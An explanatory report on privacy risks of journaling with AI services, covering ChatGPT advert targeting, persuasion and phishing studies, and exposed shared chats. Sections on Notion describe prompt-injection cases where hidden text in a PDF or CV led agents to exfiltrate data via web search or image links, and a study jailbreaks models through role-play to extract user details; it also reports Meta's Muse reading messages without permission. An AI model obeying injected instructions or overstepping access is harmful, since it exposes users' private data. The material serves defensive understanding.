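OpenAI has published five principles for advertising in ChatGPT. Adverts should support its mission by making AI more accessible, and they should not influence answers. Conversations should stay private from advertisers. Users should have control over personalisation and some way to avoid adverts. OpenAI also promises to put trust ahead of revenue and not to optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. The privacy principle restricts who sees a conversation but leaves OpenAI free to use it for advertising, so it would do little for a diarist who objects to anyone making money from an entry about Dana.

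### Consent and legitimate interests in Europe

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. One basis is consent, and another is "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without consent when it has a good enough reason and the person's interests do not outweigh that reason. The person can object afterwards.

According to the 24 August 2026 version of its Europe privacy policy, OpenAI relies on consent as its legal basis for personalised adverts, which may use past chats, the user's reactions to earlier adverts and information from advertisers. It relies on legitimate interests for generic adverts, which still use the current chat and the user's location, time of day and device type. A European on the Free plan can therefore refuse personalisation and still see an advert that matches what they have just written.

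OpenAI's August policy is less protective than some earlier reports suggested. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* described a policy update of 2 June under which only users who had opted in would see adverts, with consent as the legal basis, but the August policy does not work that way. On 18 August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced the expansion to 31 European countries, scheduled for the following week.

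The consent rule has little effect in most of Europe for now, because personalised adverts are not yet available in the EEA or Switzerland. Notebookcheck reported this at the launch, and OpenAI's help page still listed the same exception in October. The help page does not mention the United Kingdom, which the Europe privacy policy also covers.

Generic adverts raise a harder legal question when the current chat is about something like health, because legitimate interests is not among the exceptions that allow a company to process special-category data, such as health information. OpenAI would presumably answer that it keeps adverts away from such chats. But, as with the safety checks, software has to process a chat to find out that it is sensitive.

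### What advertisers receive and what they can supply

OpenAI promises not to share a user's conversations, memories, name, email address, precise location or IP address with advertisers. Advertisers get totals, such as the number of views and clicks. If a user messages an advertiser through an advert, the advertiser sees those messages.

An advertiser can learn more from a click than from the totals. The click takes the user to the advertiser's website, where the advertiser can record the visit and may be able to tell which advert led to it. If a law firm writes an advert for people who are discussing divorce, it can reasonably guess that someone who arrives through that advert was discussing divorce, even though it hasn't seen the chat.

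Advertisers may also send OpenAI details of purchases, according to its Europe privacy policy. They can supply lists of people as well. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) thought most users probably did not know this. His outlet, the news site 404 Media, ran its own adverts in ChatGPT in October to see how the system worked.

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) reports that an advertiser, which could be a large company or "essentially a random person", can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers. OpenAI checks which of them belong to ChatGPT users, and the advertiser can then direct adverts at those users or exclude them. A shop could use this to reach its existing customers, or to avoid paying to advertise to people who have already bought something.

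Advertisers can upload the addresses as they are or "hash" them first, which turns each address into a code that is hard to reverse. OpenAI can hash its own users' addresses the same way and look for matching codes, so hashing mainly protects people on the list who do not use ChatGPT. Meta's system hashes raw lists when an advertiser uploads them. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked whether it also does this.

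OpenAI told 404 Media that it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours and that advertisers cannot see which individuals matched. Advertisers can target a list with adverts only if it matches at least 25,000 users, which should stop them from singling out one person. Lists with fewer matches can be used only to exclude people. PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* reports that exclusion lists once had the same minimum.

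In principle, that combination could let someone single out one user by uploading a list of 25,000 and then excluding everyone else on it. If the advert was about divorce, a single view in the totals would suggest that this person had been discussing divorce. OpenAI may well check for this or withhold very small totals, and 404 Media did not report any such attack. In the EEA, OpenAI's policy requires consent for information from advertisers, which would presumably include uploaded lists.

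### Adverts and sensitive chats

OpenAI does not allow adverts near sensitive topics, "including personal health, mental health, or politics", so the diary entry about a panic attack should have no advert below it. OpenAI also bans political adverts. But it has relaxed its rules on who may advertise. In *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) reported in August that some health and finance companies could now advertise, and that the rules had changed four times since March. These companies' adverts still may not appear beside a conversation about personal health.

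The rule covers where an advert appears, but OpenAI's help page contains no promise that a sensitive chat won't influence adverts in later, unrelated chats. A user with both switches on might write about panic attacks on Monday, see no adverts, and then ask for a recipe on Tuesday. OpenAI's commitment not to infer characteristics from sensitive data suggests that it may exclude Monday's chat when choosing Tuesday's advert, but the help page does not confirm this.

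OpenAI makes a clearer promise about medical records. Its *Health privacy policy* states that the company does not use data from connected health accounts to target adverts. This covers data a user brings in from another health service, but not what the same person types into a diary entry.

### Meta's use of AI chats

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use conversations with its own assistant, Meta AI, to choose posts and adverts across its platforms. In Meta's example, someone who chats with the assistant about hiking might later see adverts for hiking boots. Users could not opt out of this and still use Meta AI. The change initially excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

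ChatGPT's adverts appear inside ChatGPT, where users may connect them with what they have been writing. Meta, by contrast, can use a subject from a private chat to personalise someone's Facebook or Instagram feed, and combine it with years of their likes and follows. OpenAI also gives users more control by letting them turn personalisation off.

Meta's stated rule on sensitive subjects goes further. Meta promised not to use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people adverts. The promise applies to adverts anywhere on its platforms, not only those beside the chat, and the list is close to the GDPR's special categories. Neither company's list includes marriages or friendships, so Dana's plan to leave her husband could help either company choose an advert.

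## Experiments in persuading and deceiving people with their own details

Companies that choose adverts based on people's chats assume that knowing about someone makes them easier to influence. The fear that a thief with a stolen journal could talk its author out of money rests on the same assumption. Researchers have tested it in political debates, with chatbots that try to get personal information out of people, and with fake emails. They used survey answers, details that participants supplied during the study, or facts already on the public web, rather than stolen journals, so applying the results to diaries takes some guesswork.

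### Political arguments with and without personal details

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 people for ten-minute online debates on American political and social questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" when choosing its arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

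The team took debates between two people without personal details as the baseline. The table gives the change from that baseline in the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without details | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

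(The interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, there may have been no effect.)

GPT-4 with personal details clearly beat humans without them, although participants recognised it as an AI in about three out of four debates. That comparison changes both the debater and the information, so measuring the effect of the details requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference between those two conditions (P = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues withdrew that result in an *Author Correction* (September 2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the details raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07).

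The change from 0.04 to 0.07 is small, and the evidence was modest even before the correction. The details may have helped GPT-4 a great deal, but the experiment can't rule out that they made no difference.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model set up to change their minds, then rated the statements again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

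The experiments tested three ways of personalising the conversations. The simplest was to give the model the participant's first rating and written reasons for it. The second was to train models on data that also included nine demographic and political facts about each person. In the third, a separate model used all this information to pick whichever draft reply seemed most likely to persuade that participant. Conversations without personalisation shifted opinions by 8.5 points on average, and personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5%. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

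Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked much better, adding 2.29 points compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive. But the most persuasive models made more false claims when given this instruction.

### Why the two studies differ

After the correction, the two studies conflict less than they first seemed to. Salvi and colleagues held only 150 debates with each type of opponent, too few to detect a gain as small as 5%. Their interval includes both a very large benefit and almost none.

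Their best estimate is still much higher, and differences in set-up may account for some of the gap. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences in each of a debate's three stages. With so little space, choosing the argument most likely to suit a particular person could matter a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues let their models present many facts over about seven turns, which may have left less for personalisation to add. The debates also made participants defend a side, and they tended to finish more attached to it unless their opponent was GPT-4 with access to their personal details. People who simply chatted with a model did not become more attached to a side in this way.

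The type of information probably doesn't explain the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues often gave their models a person's own reasons for holding an opinion, which seem more useful in an argument than the person's age or job.

An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, also found no advantage in tailoring. GPT-4's political messages were persuasive, but those adapted to the reader were no more so than generic ones. The paper suggests that the best argument for a policy may depend little on who hears it. Meanwhile, models have become better at arguing in general. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions.

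However, politics may be a poor test of how useful private writing is to a persuader. A journal entry about a panic attack on a tram would help little in an argument about school uniforms, but more in selling a treatment for anxiety. Charity appeals are a little closer to that kind of selling. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals written for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. A persuader who relies on a mistaken profile could therefore do worse than one who has no profile at all, and mistakes were common when models inferred facts from real chat histories.

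### Chatbots designed to collect personal information

In the persuasion studies, the researchers supplied the personal details. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a chatbot could get such details from users. They recruited 502 people who had used AI chatbots before and randomly assigned each person to one of 12 versions, each pairing one of three freely downloadable models with one of four sets of instructions.

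The researchers built the chatbots using only written instructions. One set of instructions produced an ordinary chatbot, and the others produced three malicious ones. The "direct" chatbot asked for personal information in every reply. The "user-benefit" chatbot answered the user's question first and then asked. The "reciprocal" chatbot did the same, but also sympathised, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. The models refused plain instructions to collect personal details, but complied when told to play a role such as a detective.

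Participants could talk about whatever they liked. They knew they were testing a chatbot, but the researchers did not reveal the full purpose until afterwards. The ordinary chatbot collected almost nothing. More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot gave away some personal information, compared with 24% of those shown a form that offered a more personalised chat in return for their details. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, and health and income less often.

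The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most personal information, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot collected less than either, but still far more than the ordinary one. According to the paper's abstract, social strategies like the reciprocal chatbot's are the most effective "while minimizing perceived risks". That is wrong if effectiveness means the amount of information collected, but defensible if it also includes users' reactions.

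People thought the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much, rated them as riskier, and more often admitted to giving them false answers. Zhan and colleagues checked a sample of these admissions against the recruitment website's records and confirmed that 40 people had lied. Sixteen had talked to a direct chatbot, 17 to a user-benefit one, four to a reciprocal one and three to an ordinary one. Users trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the ordinary one. It therefore seems to have gathered fewer but more reliable facts than the direct and user-benefit chatbots, from people less likely to notice that anything was wrong.

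The reciprocal chatbot is probably the most worrying for someone who keeps a journal with an AI service, because it behaves much as people hope a confidant will. Third parties can publish their own chatbots on several platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, which holds more than three million, according to Zhan and colleagues. The experiment is not evidence that any of these were built to collect secrets. It was also a university study, and people may be more open with a university's chatbot than with a stranger's.

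A service with a memory can also build on what users have already told it. For *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot every day for five days. One version received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a summary of a long survey about their life, and a third received no personal information. The researchers found that repeated use was the main cause of changes in how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful and competent they thought it was. Personalisation had some effect on how people shared information and responded to advice. The chatbot was meant to help, so the study didn't test what a dishonest one could do with the same information.

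### Phishing emails written for one person

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving up information, money or access. In phishing, a common form, the sender of a message pretends to be someone the recipient would trust and usually asks them to follow a link. In spear phishing, the sender adapts the message to a particular person. A human used to have to do some research on each target, so spear phishing made sense mainly against people with a lot to lose.

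In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues provided early evidence that a model could do this work. They divided 101 people into four groups and sent them phishing emails. In the control group, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for emails from human experts and for fully automated emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. If the groups were about equal in size, the gap between 54% and 56% is less than one person, so the study could not rank these three methods. All three did much better than the control emails.

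A later version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports that the automated tool built an accurate profile of its target in 88% of cases. It estimates that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. It also tested AI detection of phishing as a defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly and mistook no genuine emails for phishing.

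Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much bigger trial with 7,741 people as part of a university's security training. Given only an email address, their software searched the web for it, had a language model condense the first five results into a profile, and had another model write an email based on that profile. Each message cost about three cents.

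Generic phishing emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, and it made no difference whether a person or a model had written them. Emails personalised by AI got clicks from 10.0%, and those personalised by hand got 24.2%. That gap may have narrowed since, because the researchers deliberately used fairly simple models that run on local computers. *AI Goes Phishing*, an account of the trial by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, notes that participants knew they were in a study and had already had security training. Both would tend to lower the click rates.

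People with a low or medium amount of public information were the most likely to click, which suggests that more detail doesn't always make an attack stronger. People with many public web pages may be used to strangers knowing about their work, or the models may have picked worse details when they had more to choose from. A long journal might also lead a model to pick worse details.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, looked more closely at which details help persuade people. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for their name, workplace, job title, responsibilities, a colleague's first name and a project they shared with that colleague. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person using increasing amounts of this information. Participants, who knew the emails were fake, rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do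 with it.

| Details given to GPT-4o | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a colleague and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

People were clearly more willing to click than in the first row only when GPT-4o had the colleague's name and the project. A stranger would have the most trouble finding those details online, and diaries are full of such details. GPT-4o mentioned the colleague in 300 of the 358 emails in the last row, and people said they would open the link in 47.3% of those 300. The paper's figures imply about 21% for the other 58, which is lower than for emails that used only the workplace. That is a small group, and GPT-4o selected which emails mentioned the colleague, so other differences between the emails may explain the gap. Still,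 the gap suggests that naming someone the reader knew accounted for much of the increase.

Wrong details made people suspicious. One participant saw through an email that mentioned lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans". Messages that arrived by an unexpected route also raised suspicion, such as an email about something their employer would have phoned about.

People's statements about what they would do with an email they know is fake are weak evidence of how they would treat a real one. But the results point in the same direction as Czybik and colleagues' field trial, which measured actual clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used a model to write emails based on people's public social media posts, and readers rated the more personalised emails as less suspicious.

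### What a fraudster could use from a journal

Suppose a thief obtains several months of a man's journal entries. The man's mother died in March, he has been seeing a Dr Pryce because he can't sleep, and he doesn't know how he will pay for the funeral.

After a death, relatives hear from banks, insurers, pension schemes and government offices they have never dealt with, so his bereavement would make a letter from an unfamiliar sender less surprising. The journal also gives the date of the death, which indicates when such letters would normally arrive.

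The doctor's name could make him believe that a sender is genuine, because few people outside his family and the surgery know whom he sees. The colleague's name seems to have had a similar effect on the participants in Francia and colleagues' study, though a doctor's name might carry more authority.

A thief who reads about the money worry learns what the writer would most like to hear. When Francia and colleagues asked participants to explain their ratings, 72 comments described an offer, favour or reward as making an email more convincing, and 23 described one as suspicious. The request itself usually made an email less believable, with participants citing it as a warning sign 123 times and as a reason to believe the email only 38 times.

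A stranger might learn some of this without the journal, since death notices are public and many people worry about funeral costs. But the journal links these facts to one man and records them in his own words. A model could also find them quickly in hundreds of pages, so the thief would not need a wealthy target to make the search worthwhile.

The thief could also draw wrong conclusions from the journal. Dr Pryce might be a friend's doctor, or the man might have paid the bill since he wrote about it. An email with either mistake would probably make him suspicious. If the details were all correct, his best protection would be to ring the surgery on a number he already had, because knowing private facts doesn't prove who someone is.

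The persuasion and phishing experiments are little help in judging the risk of extortion, because a blackmailer doesn't have to pose as anyone. The threat depends on having a real secret and being able to send it to someone the victim wants to keep it from. A thief with the entry about Dana could threaten to tell Mark that she is leaving him, and demand money from Dana or from the diarist, who broke a promise by writing it down.

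### Documented theft and fraud

Criminals have stolen AI chats. In December 2025, security researchers found Chrome extensions that posed as productivity tools and secretly copied people's conversations with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other chatbots. More than 900,000 people had downloaded them, according to *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The most popular one had 600,000 users and carried Google's "Featured" badge, which many people would take as a sign that it was safe. The extensions have since been removed.

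Criminals have also used AI to defraud people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers wrote some of their material with ChatGPT and also used an automated chatbot. Targets who believe they have met someone will usually talk about themselves, so romance scammers don't need a stolen diary to learn personal details.

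A well-documented public case of someone using leaked AI chats to defraud or blackmail the people who wrote them is hard to find. This is only weak reassurance, because the victim of a convincing fraud may never learn where the details came from, and a blackmail victim has reason not to tell anyone.

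## Notion's assistant and hidden instructions in private notes

An attacker can target an assistant that already has permission to read someone's private text. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the assistant will read, such as a web page, file or email, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker doesn't need the user's password and, unlike with the browser extensions that stole AI chats, doesn't need the user to install anything.

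Security researchers have twice demonstrated this with Notion, an app people use for journals, personal notes, and shared work documents. Its AI assistant can read and edit a user's pages. In September 2025, version 3.0 added agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own and can connect to other services, such as Gmail.

### How text left Notion

The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes a demonstration by the security company CodeIntegrity soon after the agents were released. The researchers made a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report and hid text in it that read like an internal work instruction. When a user uploaded the file and asked for a summary, the agent also collected confidential client data and sent it to an outside server. It sent the data through its web search tool, which fetches web pages by sending requests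 that can include other text. The agent was running on Claude Sonnet 4, then one of the most advanced models.

On 22 September, Notion announced that it had improved its detection of hidden instructions, including those in attached files. Users would now have to approve any suspicious or model-written link before an agent opened it, and administrators could turn off the agents' web access.

Three months later, researchers found another way to extract data from Notion. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a test in which a user uploads a job applicant's CV and asks the assistant to update the notes on that person in a hiring tracker. The CV contains instructions, invisible to a human reader, that lead the assistant to add an image to the tracker and put the tracker's text in the image's web address. When the user's browser requests the image from its server, the server's owner receives that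 text, which included salary expectations and comments on candidates.

Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside site only after it had saved the edit and the browser had requested the image, so refusing did not prevent the leak. September's approval rule covered links that an agent opened, but this leak went through the user's browser.

The demonstration does not show how often a real attack would have worked. Notion used a language model to scan uploaded files and warn about malicious ones, and PromptArmor did not focus on bypassing that scan. It argued that an attacker could use hidden instructions to fool the scanning model too, or put them somewhere Notion did not seem to scan, such as a web page.

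PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, which receives such reports for other companies. HackerOne closed the report five days later as "not applicable". Notion's own team had not seen the report when PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026, but Notion fixed the flaw that night. The fix Notion confirmed was for document edits. PromptArmor had also described a smaller weakness in Notion's email-drafting assistant, which could leak the user's request and any documents mentioned in it.

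Both leaks were demonstrations by researchers, and no real victim appears in either account. A victim might not have noticed much, though, because the user in the September test had asked for a summary, and the user in the January test saw a warning that seemed to have arrived in time.

The documents in these tests were work files, but a journal in the same app would be no safer. The January test extracted only the page the user was working on. An agent with permission to search everything could also look for old entries, and the attacker would not need to know what was in them. An instruction to find anything about health or relationships could turn up the entry about Dana.

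### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

A model receives everything, including any documents, as one sequence of text. The service can mark where a document begins and ends, but the marks are part of the same sequence. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions in content and can't reliably distinguish between instructions based on where they came from.

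Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a box meant for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the data to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and data through the same input, so this fix isn't available.

A model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. Someone might keep a note that says "at the end of each month, list the days I slept badly" and want the assistant to act on it. The model can't tell from the words alone whether the user wrote them or pasted them in from a website.

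Companies also use filters that try to recognise malicious text. Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the instructions. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. (The model might still refuse to obey what got through.)

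Notion acknowledges that no system offers perfect protection and warns that smaller models, which are usually faster and cheaper, "may be more vulnerable to prompt injection". It takes responsibility for the agent's safety but leaves the settings for outside content to the customer. That may suit a company with an administrator, but someone who keeps a diary in Notion probably doesn't know those settings exist.

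### The three conditions for a leak

Willison identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: it can read private data, it reads material that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out. The January demonstration met all three, and taking away any one of them would have prevented the leak:

| Condition | In the demonstration | How to remove it | What the user loses |
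|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | The hiring tracker | Keep the assistant away from private pages | Help with those pages |
| Material from strangers | The applicant's CV | Give the assistant only the user's own writing | Help with web pages, email and other people's files |
| A way out | An image on an outside server | Block all contact with outside servers | Web search and anything the assistant does on other sites |

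An attacker can't steal private data from an assistant that has none, or give instructions to one that reads only what the user wrote. If the assistant can't send anything out, it might still follow a stranger's instruction to find the entry about Dana, but the entry would stay on the user's screen. Removing one condition stops only the leak, so an assistant that can't send data out could still follow an instruction to delete notes or give bad advice.

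It's easy to overlook a condition that is present. People who keep a journal in a notes app often save recipes, articles and emails there too, and a saved page can still contain hidden instructions months later. It's also hard to identify every way data can leave the app. Willison points out that loading an image, or offering the user a link to click, can be enough to send data out.

Companies usually respond to an attack by blocking the route it used to send data out. Willison's 2025 article names 17 AI products or features with this kind of flaw, including ChatGPT, Slack and Claude's iPhone app, and reports that the companies fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly in this way. Notion's two fixes took the same approach, which can leave other routes open, as the September fix did with the image route.

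OpenAI has tried to block many routes for data theft at once with an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. It turns off live browsing, agent mode and deep research (a feature that searches many websites to write a report), as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. According to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction*, the security company Check Point still found a way to get chats out of the desktop app with Lockdown Mode on, which OpenAI fixed on 18 September.

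Email assistants meet the first two conditions as soon as someone connects an inbox, because an inbox is private and anyone with the address can put text in it. In January 2026, Willison described a flaw in Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions in one message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages, to an attacker's online form. This too was a vulnerability report, and Superhuman treated it as urgent and fixed the flaw.

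### Dots and Muse

Personal agents are assistants that keep working between conversations and act through a user's accounts. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Forkast, it can reach email, payments, calendars, health data, smart home devices and shopping. OpenAI's equivalents, called dots, each have their own computer on OpenAI's systems and work across the apps the user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that it was extending them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In one of its examples, a dot notices that someone's internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal.

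To do that, the dot has to read the bill, look at other companies' websites and perhaps contact one of them. An agent like this meets all three conditions by design. Someone who uses Notion's assistant only to search a journal could turn off web access and lose little, but a personal agent that couldn't read outside material or act on other sites would have little use.

An agent with access to several accounts also brings together information that used to be separate. A thief who reads a journal learns that its author is seeing a Dr Pryce. An attacker who takes over an agent might also find the appointment in the calendar, the test results in the inbox and a record of the payment on the bank's website, without having to work out which accounts the person has.

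OpenAI and Meta both acknowledge the danger. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls the attack a "frontier security challenge", and Nolan (2025) reported that OpenAI expects some such attacks on AI browsers will probably persist. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta, writes that the company's staff gave early versions access to their own inboxes and calendars and let them run unattended, "which didn't always work out as planned". Sheasha adds that Muse will still make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes target it through the data it reads.

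Meta therefore designed Muse on the assumption that an attacker may already be influencing the agent. Each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual computer, in a compartment without access to the user's real passwords. A separate program called Sentinel, which the agent can't override, checks everything that leaves the machine. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that allows the action and asks the user if it finds none.

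This is stronger than instructing a model to be careful, because Sentinel can stop a message even after the agent has followed an injected instruction. It still depends on good policies and attentive users. If someone has already allowed Muse to send email, Sentinel may not distinguish a message containing a stolen diary entry from any other unless it also examines the contents closely. People who approve many harmless requests every day may also stop reading them before approving.

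In tests before the launch, prompt injections occasionally got past Muse's safeguards, Mathrubhumi reported. Meta had outside researchers attack the system and used their findings to strengthen it. The company now offers anyone up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user, which suggests it expects such attacks to be difficult but possible.

OpenAI uses some similar measures. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a protected workspace, secure sign-ins, rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) gives more detail from OpenAI's help pages. A dot can sign in to a website with a saved login once the user approves. If the login comes from the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password. Users have to carry out the most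 sensitive actions, such as transferring money, themselves, and dots are meant to ask before paying or booking. OpenAI says its defences against hidden instructions reduce the risk of unwanted actions "but they do not eliminate it".

Hiding the password prevents an attacker from stealing it, but a dot that has signed in to someone's webmail can still read the mail. It stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval can cover many later visits. The restrictions on payments also do little to protect private writing, since a diary entry can leak without a payment.

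Users can reduce the exposure by having a dot ask before it opens each new website, and OpenAI advises against the option that always allows access. They can also sign a dot out of a site by clearing its browser data. As of early December, however, users could not view or delete individual dot memories, Xcelcor notes, and turning off ChatGPT's memory stops ChatGPT and the dot from sharing memories but doesn't delete the dot's existing ones.

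A personal agent can also overstep its permissions without an attacker. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reported one such case in September. Private messages involve at least two people, and Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Muse can build a memory of a user's friends, family and contacts, including people who never signed up. If Dana had sent her news by text, an agent connected to her friend's messages could have read it before the friend wrote about it in a diary.

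## Shared chat links and databases that exposed conversations

Private conversations can also become public without anyone attacking an assistant. Some users have pressed a share button without realising who could see the chat, and some companies have left databases of chats open to strangers.

### What the share button creates

Suppose the diarist wants to show a sister ChatGPT's reply about the panic attack and presses "Share". ChatGPT copies the conversation so far to a web page and provides a link. On a personal account, anyone with the link can open the page, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. The copy can include images and uploaded files, but it doesn't include later messages unless the diarist updates it. OpenAI omits the diarist's name by default, but Dana's name still appears in the text of the conversation.

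The link has no expiry date. Turning off model training doesn't affect it, and neither does locking the chat.

Claude's public links are similar, although they leave out attached files. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* describes each address as a long random string that nobody can guess. The page stays private only while everyone who has the address keeps it secret. If the sister posts the link in a forum to ask for advice, strangers can read the whole entry.

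### How search engines find the page

Search engines find pages using crawlers, programs that open web pages and follow their links to others. A crawler can't guess a random address, but it can find one that someone has posted publicly or that the company has included in a public list of its pages.

A website owner can use a file called robots.txt to list the parts of a site that crawlers should not open, or attach a "noindex" instruction to a page to keep it out of search results. Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex* explains that Google has to open a page to see the noindex instruction, so the instruction doesn't work if robots.txt keeps the crawler out. Google may then still list the page's address if another site links to it.

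This may have contributed to an incident with Claude in July 2026, when members of a Reddit forum discovered that a particular Google search produced a long list of shared chats. Some reportedly contained cryptocurrency wallet keys, names and addresses (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). TechCrunch journalists also found medical material and files with the names and phone numbers of young children, according to Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*.

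Anthropic said that it does not give search engines a list of shared chats, and that a chat becomes searchable only after someone posts its link where a search engine can see it. When Search Engine Journal checked Claude's share pages on 27 July, it found a noindex instruction, which tells search engines to leave a page out of their results, but a robots.txt block stopped them from reading it. It could not establish whether Anthropic had used the same set-up when Google first found the chats. The two explanations could both be right, since Google could have discovered an address through a public post and then been blocked from seeing the instruction to leave it out.

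### Copies that outlive the link

A user can turn off a shared link so the page no longer loads, but Google may keep listing the address until its crawler returns, which can take months. Anyone who has continued a shared ChatGPT conversation in their own account keeps their copy. Screenshots and copies in web archives also remain, and Anthropic advises users to contact any site that has saved a copy.

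After the July incident, the chats soon disappeared from the Google search that had revealed them, but Nolan found that many of the links still worked. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that people had already archived and circulated copies. Google also still listed Claude "artifacts", the documents and small apps that people make with Claude. Users publish those separately, so unsharing a chat does not remove an artifact made in it.

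Other sharing designs limit exposure. Claude now shares chats by email invitation by default, and Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people* explains that an invitation works only for the address that received it. DuckDuckGo's *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai* describes links that expire after 30 days. Both measures make it harder for a forgotten link to reach a stranger, though an invited reader can still take a screenshot.

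### What users knew when they shared

AI companies have often pointed out that users chose to share these chats. How much that choice meant depends on what the service told them:

| Service | What the user did | What the service disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Created a link and ticked a box | The chat could appear in search results |
| Grok, 2025 | Created a link | No warning that the chat could become public |
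| Meta AI, 2025 | Posted to a feed in the app | No clear warning about the audience until June |
| Claude, 2026 | Created a link | "Anyone with the link" could view it |

ChatGPT's users had the clearest warning, because they had to tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". But many seem to have misunderstood it or ticked it by accident, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*. Someone sending a link to a friend might easily assume the chat had to be "discoverable" for the friend to open it. Fast Company found almost 4,500 of these chats on Google, some about mental health. Nolan later put the total at almost 100,000.

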